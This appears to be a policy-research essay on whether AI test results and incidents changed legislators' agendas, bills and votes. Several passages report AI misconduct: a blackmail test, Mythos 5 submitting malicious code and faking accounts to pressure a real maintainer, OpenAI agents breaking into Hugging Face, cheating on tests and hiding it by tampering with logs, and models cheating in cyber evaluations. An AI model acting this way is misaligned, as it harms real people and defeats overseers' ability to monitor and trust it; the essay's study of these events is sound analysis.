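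Legislators may have quoted the findings that the news emphasized. The Stack, a technology publication, described the biology results for Opus 4 and then introduced the blackmail test with the words "Grabbing more headlines". Perrigo's article is a counterexample, because a major magazine made the threshold decision its lead story. Two articles can't show which finding got more coverage overall. Press coverage may not have mattered much in Dunn's case, since he credited Clark's newsletter.

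Members of a committee usually have about five minutes each, including the witness's answers. Casar's letters, which had no such limit, gave more detail, which supports the idea that time is a constraint. But the result of the planning trial can be stated in about ten seconds: "Novices using the model scored two and a half times as high as novices with only the internet, just within the company's own limit." Witnesses also find time for numbers. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a published five-minute opening statement, puts the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

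The ten-second sentence raises further questions, however, such as what the novices were doing and why the limit is 2.8 instead of 2. A threat or a lie needs no such explanation, because listeners already believe that a machine shouldn't threaten people or lie to them. Of the explanations, the need for a baseline fits threshold results best. It fits blackmail rates less well, since most people would consider zero the proper rate. A speaker may omit a blackmail rate because they have already made the point with the story, or because an opponent could respond to a percentage by asking about the test conditions. The experiments on memory suggest that listeners would soon forget the rate anyway.

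Even a simple rate depends on what one counts, so a legislator can quote one honestly and a hostile colleague can still fairly object to it. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later ran an automated search of a larger set of transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. By then the company knew of four incidents, and the search found no others as severe. Four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million, about 50 times lower than the first rate.

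### Numbers that do reach hearings

Some figures do reach legislators. On 30 September 2026 a Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The witnesses listed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) include Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who both lead organisations that test AI models.

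*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter gave counts of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, this time with the total that OpenAI had launched. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an AI system that rapidly tried thousands of password combinations against a water utility in Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems might exchange messages that people can't follow, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that it had already happened. Each of these numbers measures the scale or speed of an event, and a listener can understand it without knowing how a test was designed.

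In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, a post published the same day, Hobbhahn (2026) writes that when Claude was asked to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The May 2025 figure almost certainly comes from the Opus 4 card, where Anthropic reported an average best speedup of 2.993 on a task of this kind. The model fell short of the threshold of 4, which was the speedup that an expert's solution achieved. Hobbhahn's post omits the threshold and compares the figure with Claude's own later score, which makes it much easier to quote. If Anthropic kept the task the same, the threshold would have been little use by April 2026 anyway, because the later score of 52 is 13 times the expert's speedup. The comparison covers only one programming task, so a senator can't use it to judge how much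 faster AI research as a whole has become.

Witnesses supplied these numbers. The senators Liu quotes argued mainly about legal liability and whether China would also slow down. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, came closest to asking for a rate. He worried that policymakers don't know the full scale of such incidents because companies may never report many of them.

### The numbers in statutes

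Legislators do write numbers into AI laws, but generally not risk thresholds or measured rates. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophes in which a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law contains no test score. It lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds and requires them to publish how they define and assess them.

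Computing power is easier to legislate partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Parameters are the adjustable values inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's line. Training it on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, and a court could check it. Revenue is even easier to check because accountants already audit it. Courts and insurers also routinely count deaths and damage.

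A test score depends on many other choices. In one biology test in the Opus 4 card, the model's average score was 0.45, but when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question, it was 0.81. If a statute set its threshold at 0.6, whether it covered the model would depend on which method the drafters meant. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. For a task such as breaking into a computer, where success is obvious, the best attempt would be the better measure.

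UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an agent's measured capability also changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing power it may use. The institute also found models cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. A law that included a score would need rules on computing limits and cheating, and drafters would have to revise them often. A threshold can also quickly become useless. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had already passed the experts' average on the virology test with images, so a law based on that test would have stopped distinguishing between new Claude models before Opus 4 came out.

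A serious weakness of the statutory numbers is that none of them measures what a model can do. Training compute is at best a rough guide to danger, since better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Revenue indicates who can afford to comply. A legislator can defend a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as administrable without citing, or even knowing, any test result. This is one reason the passage of an AI law containing numbers is weak evidence that test results influenced anyone.

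### Turning one incident into a rate

Researchers can sometimes add a rate to an account of a single incident. UK AISI did so after an incident in its own laboratory, separate from those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that month. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Some of the agents had taken action against real people and organisations.

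In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

The original test produced rates, but retellings seldom include them. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical report, which lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts by the models tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. These rates cover all kinds of unsanctioned action, and only one of the nine Mythos 5 runs was the famous attack.

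For that attack, the institute's researchers went back to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 steps while another program simulated the outside world, so nothing reached the real internet. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

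With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The 95% interval is about 4% to 30%, which is wide but excludes zero.

The replays also tested Mythos 5's justification that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reached this conclusion for bad reasons, such as the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also contain. It gave such invalid reasons more often than any other model they tested.

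Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers think may have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results.

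A legislator could easily misquote these findings. "It attacked every time" is true of the replays with 16 edits, but those all began when the model was already about to attack. In the original test, one run in 43 led to this attack. The replays measure how hard the model is to stop once it has started, which matters for rules on monitoring, but not how often it starts. To address that, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in a second evaluation with 100 different simulated scenarios. They also recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is simulated, partly because some models make the same remark in real use.

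News coverage emphasized the original incident over the measured rates. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported the October findings under a headline about that incident. Legislators also had few early chances to use the findings. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) noted on 4 September that the Senate would be in recess until the 14th. The hearing on rogue agents took place on 30 September and used Hugging Face as its main example. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which introduced the replays, appeared on 23 October, too late for that hearing and eleven days before the congressional elections.

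Only a search of transcripts and letters could show whether any legislator has cited the replays since then. One result would suit a hearing unusually well: "It had a note telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 tries." The sentence is short, and listeners need no baseline to understand it because everyone expects the number to be zero.

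## Cases in which a test result might have changed a position or a vote

A finding can be well suited to a hearing without changing anyone's position or vote. News of AI tests or test accidents preceded four decisions that it might have influenced: a lopsided Senate vote on state AI laws in 2025, the success of a California bill a year after a stronger one failed, a House bill that appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and a senator's proposal of new penalties for AI companies in September 2026. Such news has preceded almost every decision about AI since 2024, so the timing alone is weak evidence of influence.

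### A process-tracing test

The standard for influence set out earlier comes down to five questions:

1. What had the member said, sponsored or voted for before the finding?
2. Did the member learn of the finding, and when?
3. Did the position, the text or the vote change afterwards?
4. How did the member explain the change at the time?
5. Would party, constituents, lobbying or some other AI harm explain it equally well?

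Political scientists who trace processes this way distinguish *hoop tests* from *smoking guns*. A hoop test is a condition that a true claim almost has to meet. For example, a finding cannot have prompted a bill that was written before the finding came out. A smoking gun is a clue that is rarely present when a claim is true and almost never present when it is false, such as a dated memo in which an aide writes that the senator is dropping an objection because of a test.

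Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test result influenced some bill. Say the dates fall in the right order in 95% of true cases and 60% of false ones, while a memo turns up in 20% of true cases and 1% of false ones. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Clue | Chance of influence if the clue is there | Chance if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the right order | 28% | 3% |
| Memo crediting the finding | 83% | 17% |

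If a legislator took a position or cast a vote before a test result came out, the result is very unlikely to have influenced the decision. The lack of an office memo citing the result is only weak evidence against influence, because most offices never write such a memo or never release it. The public record for most of these cases includes the dates but no memo, so it can rule out influence more easily than it can establish it.

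### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4 system card, which included its blackmail test, the same day. Anthropic later published its study of 16 models, and Dunn and Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about it at a hearing. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

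Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opened with the blackmail test when he argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June. A senator following the issue could easily have read the article.

Leading opponents of the moratorium gave other reasons, which did not depend on any test in which a model threatened a fictional engineer. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. She abandoned the deal about a day later and sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium. She said that Congress shouldn't block state laws that protect people until it had passed federal laws on privacy and children's online safety. Tennessee also had a new law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Other opponents defended the right of states to legislate, and 40 state attorneys general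 and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress in protest.

The tally also exaggerates how many senators had objections. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the amendment, so it needed only four Republican votes, and it got 52. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he had clearly lost. The outcome therefore depended on a handful of Republicans, and some of them, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, had been attacking the moratorium for weeks.

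One House member, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, publicly reversed herself after voting for the bill. On 3 June she wrote that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. She added that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years. Her account is believable because it embarrassed her, but she changed her mind because of the text of the bill, not a test result.

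The blackmail story may still have strengthened a wavering senator's resolve. Finding out would require searching the floor debate, letters and staff papers from the nearly six weeks between the votes. But the tests are not needed to explain the outcome.

### California's second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He then asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

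The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had a new bill pending, SB 53, which then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and his office said the new law built on the report.

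This is the best-documented case of expert evidence influencing an AI statute. The bill's text changed between dated versions, the changes match the report's recommendations, and the people who made the changes credited the report. The remaining question is whether test results influenced the report.

The link from the tests to the recommendations is weaker. The final report noted that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks, and to a possible loss of control, had grown since March. The tests that Anthropic published in May were part of that growth. But the March draft had already recommended the same sorts of measure, so the May tests fail the hoop test because they were published too late to be the source of the recommendations. Earlier tests could have contributed, but the report also drew lessons from the history of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, and it would be arbitrary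 to credit any one source.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but differences between the bills could explain this even if his views never changed. SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory auditors and the general duty of care. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, formally endorsed SB 53.

The legislature passed both bills, so the outcomes show no reversal by the legislature as a whole. A researcher could look for individual reversals by comparing the two roll calls to find members who voted no in 2024 and yes in 2025. Those members might simply have preferred the milder 2025 bill, so interviewing them would be more useful than any further count of votes.

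### A bill that appeared two days after the breach

The chronology suggests that the FRONTIER Act was not a direct response to the Hugging Face breach, although Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) covered the two together.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Time stamp on the draft Great American AI Act |
| 4 June | Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, publish the draft |
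| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its own three incidents |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill whose first title covers advanced AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft already defined "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and the independent organisations that would check developers' work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

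The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says that the sponsors developed the bill as part of the earlier framework, and the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) says the sponsors introduced the bill on the Tuesday, the day of OpenAI's announcement, whereas Obernolte's office and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) give the Thursday. On either date, the core of the bill was already seven weeks old, so the breach can't explain it.

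OpenAI's announcement could still explain a late edit. The June draft placed oversight with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. According to CFO Dive, the July bill creates an undersecretary of commerce for AI security to receive incident reports, and it lets the department suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors collected comments on the draft for seven weeks, and the announcement came only two days before that period ended, so comments are the likelier source of most revisions. The edit history of each clause would settle whether the announcement prompted any of them.

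An earlier test result is a more plausible influence on the June draft. On 7 April, Anthropic told the Trump administration about Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Steidler, in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, calls Mythos essential to understanding the need for legislation. The timing is consistent with that view, but Steidler is a commentator at a think tank, and the sponsors gave other reasons. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniform rules and federal preemption of state laws among the drivers in their joint article. Obernolte had also co-chaired a House task force on AI whose report had already discussed preemption in December 2024. The draft also followed a new Illinois bill on advanced models and a White House executive order on AI security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, and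 either would give supporters of a single national rule a reason to hurry.

The breach gave existing bills momentum. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, Trahan called for hearings and urged Congress to advance the FRONTIER Act, saying that AI safety can't run "on the honor system". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to slow down or shut down. *AI models are escaping their cages*, a 6 August opinion article from Lieu's office, uses the incidents as its main argument and notes that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Lieu already favored limits on AI, however, and in 2023 had co-sponsored a bill to stop it from launching nuclear weapons.

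Not every bill introduced that week was a response to the breach. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing advanced models on 21 July, the same day OpenAI came forward. Warner's staff must have written it beforehand. So many AI bills were in preparation that some were bound to appear just after any incident. None of the bills had reached a vote by September, when LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act as in committee.

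### Hawley's bills before and after

Hawley's record on AI is unusually long for a Republican. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed denying AI companies a legal immunity that websites have, and later proposed a licensing system for advanced models. In September 2025 they introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. That month Hawley also joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a bill to let people sue over defective AI products. He therefore already supported both federal testing and legal liability about ten months before the breach.

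In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which said the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. Neither senator had shown many doubts, so the phrase makes better sense as an appeal to colleagues. That makes the letter a clear example of symbolic use, though it might still persuade its readers.

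Hawley also opened an investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence" in a letter to OpenAI of 9 September, which the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* quotes. The letter is a dated explanation from the member himself, the kind of evidence needed for question four. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October. New evidence was coming out at the time. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, six research groups said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other sites that nobody had disclosed.

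Hawley's investigation has another possible cause, though. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* ties it to a backlash after a former Anthropic researcher said that the top companies know AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender also dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed their fears. Hawley wrote seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but within days of those warnings. Perhaps the warnings led him to treat the breach as urgent.

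The liability proposal is the text most plausibly shaped by an incident. On 29 September Hawley announced a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is Hawley's partner on the bill. Hawley had wanted companies to pay for harm since at least 2025, but the concern with agents that hack is new and closely matches what happened in July.

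An incident probably changed what Hawley proposed without changing which side he was on. The change matters because a bill about hacking agents would impose different duties from a bill about defective chatbots. However, the public explanation includes no measured rate or threshold result.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On the afternoon of 30 September 2026, Hawley's subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee heard five witnesses: Painter of METR, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Gaudette of Dragos, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm. Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to come. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

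Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. According to Liu, Painter said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Those 700 were 7% of all the agents and 58% of those on the board, though the agents were not independent trials.

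Painter's description of the motive matters more for drafting a law. The agents found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days hiding it, including by trying to interfere with logs and disguise how they had finished their tasks. He said breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. A rule that only required stronger isolation of test environments would not address the cheating or the concealment.

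The other witnesses proposed remedies. Hobbhahn called the incidents "warning shots". He asked for independent evaluators with employee-level access throughout a model's development, and for rules to keep models' written reasoning readable. Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how they divide computing power between safety work and other research. Ohm explained that hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is a difficult standard to apply when the hacker is software. He proposed letting victims sue under the federal computer-crime statute and imposing strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where an agent's attack causes serious injury or death. Gaudette thought AI was mostly speeding up familiar attacks and asked for better sharing of threat information.

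The senators then took up different subjects. Hawley compared AI to any other product, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". He attacked AI companies for seeking an exemption from antitrust law, and said he was unsure that AI would lead to human extinction. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that if the United States paused, China would not. Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, raised fraud and harm to children and asked about transparency and incident reporting.

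Democrats focused on mandatory standards and safety reviews. Andy Kim of New Jersey saw growing recognition that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Blumenthal asked for support for the testing bill. They did not all agree about China. Gary Peters of Michigan said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since slowing down could give China an advantage. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

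Neither Liu nor Roll Call reports any senator disputing METR's figures. The senators disagreed about what to do, along lines that predate the breach. One used the testimony to support lawsuits, several to support binding standards and two to support keeping pace with China. This is roughly what Boswell's account of substantiating use would predict, and the senators resemble the Danish politicians who accepted a figure and then argued that something else mattered more.

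Party explains much of the split, but not all of it. Hawley was defying President Trump, who two weeks earlier had called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. The day before the hearing, Trump had hosted AI executives who signed voluntary commitments that he described as "morally binding". A Republican convinced by Painter would have had to contradict the president to say so. Electoral pressure is a less convincing explanation for Ernst and Peters, who both raised China, because they were leaving the Senate in January.

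The testimony may still have changed some senators' minds. Senators probably knew the facts before the hearing, since the breach had been public for ten weeks and Sanders had arranged a private briefing for them on 16 September with three AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. At the hearing on 30 September, a senator whom the breach had already persuaded would have looked like one who had always held that view. Members also come and go during Senate hearings, so they may not all have heard the same testimony.

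A legislator's beliefs can change substantially without changing their position. Suppose Scott thinks that, because of China, a needless AI law would do three times as much harm as the lack of a needed one. By the formula given earlier, he should support a law only if he is at least 75% sure that it is needed. Painter's testimony could raise his confidence from 30% to 60%, and he would still give the same speech. Ernst combined her warning about China with support for stronger safeguards, but without a record of what she thought in June, nobody can say whether this position was new.

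The sample is also small, since the two reports quote or describe eight senators. If a hearing like this one had a 10% chance of changing each senator's position, which would be an impressive effect, there would still be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of the eight changed. Finding no senator who changed position is therefore weak evidence against persuasion. Asking staff before and after a hearing would provide stronger evidence, as would watching whether Moody's interest in incident reporting leads to a co-sponsorship.

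### Verdicts by stage

The table applies the five questions at each stage. "Not shown" means that the record neither establishes influence nor rules it out.

| Case | Agenda | Bill text | Position | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Tests joined a debate already under way | No sign of influence | Blackburn and Greene changed, giving other reasons | Tests unnecessary to explain it; effect on individuals not shown |
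| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Already on it | Expert report: yes. Test results: at most one ingredient | Newsom changed, and so did the bill | Not shown |
| FRONTIER Act | Breach raised attention | Core: no. Late edits: not shown | Sponsors unchanged, Trahan more urgent | None held |
| Hawley's bills | Breach probably helped prompt an investigation | Testing bill: no. Liability bill: probably | Same side, new emphasis | None held |
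| September 2026 hearing | Breach was its main example | None yet | Not shown | None held |

The evidence is firmest for effects on the agenda, though even there the accidents of July had more effect than any staged test. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026) describes separate inquiries from the two parties. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* placed AI near the top of Congress's autumn agenda but gave a safety law little chance of passing before the election. Leaders can also prevent a vote that a finding might have changed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had already signalled that his chamber would not act before its six-week recess.

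### What roll calls can show

States have voted on AI far more often than Congress has. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) identified 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, and found 32 final-passage votes with more than 1,700 individual votes. Two people read each bill and judged whether it protected consumers. For example, they counted a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition as consumer protection, but not a Utah bill that joined universities and companies in AI research.

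In the model, a Democrat had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes on a consumer-protection bill, and a Republican had an 84% chance. Party made no clear difference on the other bills. Conservatives of either party were also less likely to support consumer protection. So party mattered on consumer-protection bills before most legislators had seen a chatbot, but most Republicans still voted yes, as legislators usually do on bills that reach a final vote.

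A party gap would stay the same if a finding raised support by five points in both parties, so it doesn't measure how much evidence mattered. A more suggestive result is that members of the committee responsible for a consumer-protection bill were more likely to vote for it. They had heard the testimony and may have learned from it, but they had also chosen the committee or helped to write the bill, and either would produce the same pattern.

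Parinandi and colleagues also report that votes on AI grew more partisan over the period, and did so faster than votes on other subjects. But the paper's printed formula for party unity subtracts one party's margin from the other's and ignores which way each voted, so a perfect party-line vote would score zero, the same as a unanimous one. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the trend measures something other than conflict between the parties. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said the study was already dated because its data end in 2022, and that lawmakers were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem.

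Researchers could use roll calls to test for influence with a different design. They would compare how the same legislators voted on similar AI bills before and after a prominent finding, then subtract the change on comparable bills about other technology. If support for AI bills rose from 60% to 70% while support for the other bills rose from 60% to 66%, the finding might account for four percentage points. No state has yet passed enough near-identical AI bills to make this comparison easy.

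### How AI became a party matter

Jacobson and colleagues studied the same early period using a survey and four case studies. Of the 129 state legislators who responded, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. They did differ on how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Only about 2% of those invited responded, so these percentages are rough.

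In the case studies, bills about transparency won support from both parties, while bills about racial bias revived old disputes. Illinois passed notification rules easily in 2019, but a proposal two years later to make employers report applicants' race lost some Republican support. This suggests that a test result about deceptive models may keep bipartisan support when it is used to argue for disclosure, but become partisan when it is used to argue for a licensing agency.

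The closest example in this literature of an AI failure swaying opponents comes from Idaho. In 2019 the state's legislature considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms to make Medicaid decisions. Jacobson and colleagues write that this interested legislators who had earlier expressed opposition, and they consider the example vital to the unanimous vote that followed.

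The Idaho case does fairly well on the five questions, since it includes a prior position, exposure to the example and a later change. But there are strong alternative explanations for the change. The bill narrowly survived its committee, and its sponsor then removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, which had been the main complaint. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had also helped to write the bill. The amendment probably won more votes than the story did. The story also concerned a real failure by the state's own government, which is very different from a staged test in a company's laboratory.

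Colorado offers a second suggestive but inconclusive case. In 2021 its legislature split along party lines over AI in insurance pricing. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition passed with some Republican support, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics, all in favour of the facial-recognition bill, had given evidence on how well the technology works and on its biases. Their evidence may have persuaded some Republicans, or the bill may just have been easier to support because only two witnesses opposed it, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce had opposed the insurance bill.

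### Lawmakers' own accounts

Legislators sometimes say that evidence persuaded them. These statements deserve more weight when they reflect badly on the speaker, as Greene's did when she admitted she had voted for a bill without knowing what was in it. Hawley risked little by citing "new, disturbing evidence", because a senator who opens an investigation needs a reason and evidence is the most respectable one available. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, as shown by the participants who wrongly denied that a false story had affected their estimates.

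ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, gives the most extensive account of legislators changing their stance on AI. In May 2025 it described briefing more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Few had known much about the subject, but more than a third later backed the group's public call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Their support is on the public record, and most had no earlier position. The experiments with Brazilian officials and American state legislators make it plausible that a private conversation would help win such support.

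The group had an incentive to report success, and it met only people who agreed to a meeting. If 25 of 70 people sign after a briefing, the rate is 36%. If the group had to invite 600 people (an invented figure) to get those 70 meetings, the rate among everyone it approached is 4%. Some of the 25 might have signed after only an e-mail. Backing a statement is also easier than defying a party whip, and because the briefings covered the risk in general, nobody can attribute the signatures to a particular test result.

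A campaign could fix the largest of these problems at almost no expense by briefing a randomly chosen half of the politicians who have agreed to meet this month and the rest three months later. Comparing the two groups' signatures just before the second round of briefings would show what the first round had added. If briefings raise support from 10% to 36%, having 35 politicians in each group would give roughly a three in four chance of detecting the increase. The campaign could also begin to answer the narrower question by giving half of those briefed a test result as a story and the other half the same result as a rate, though this would take many more politicians.
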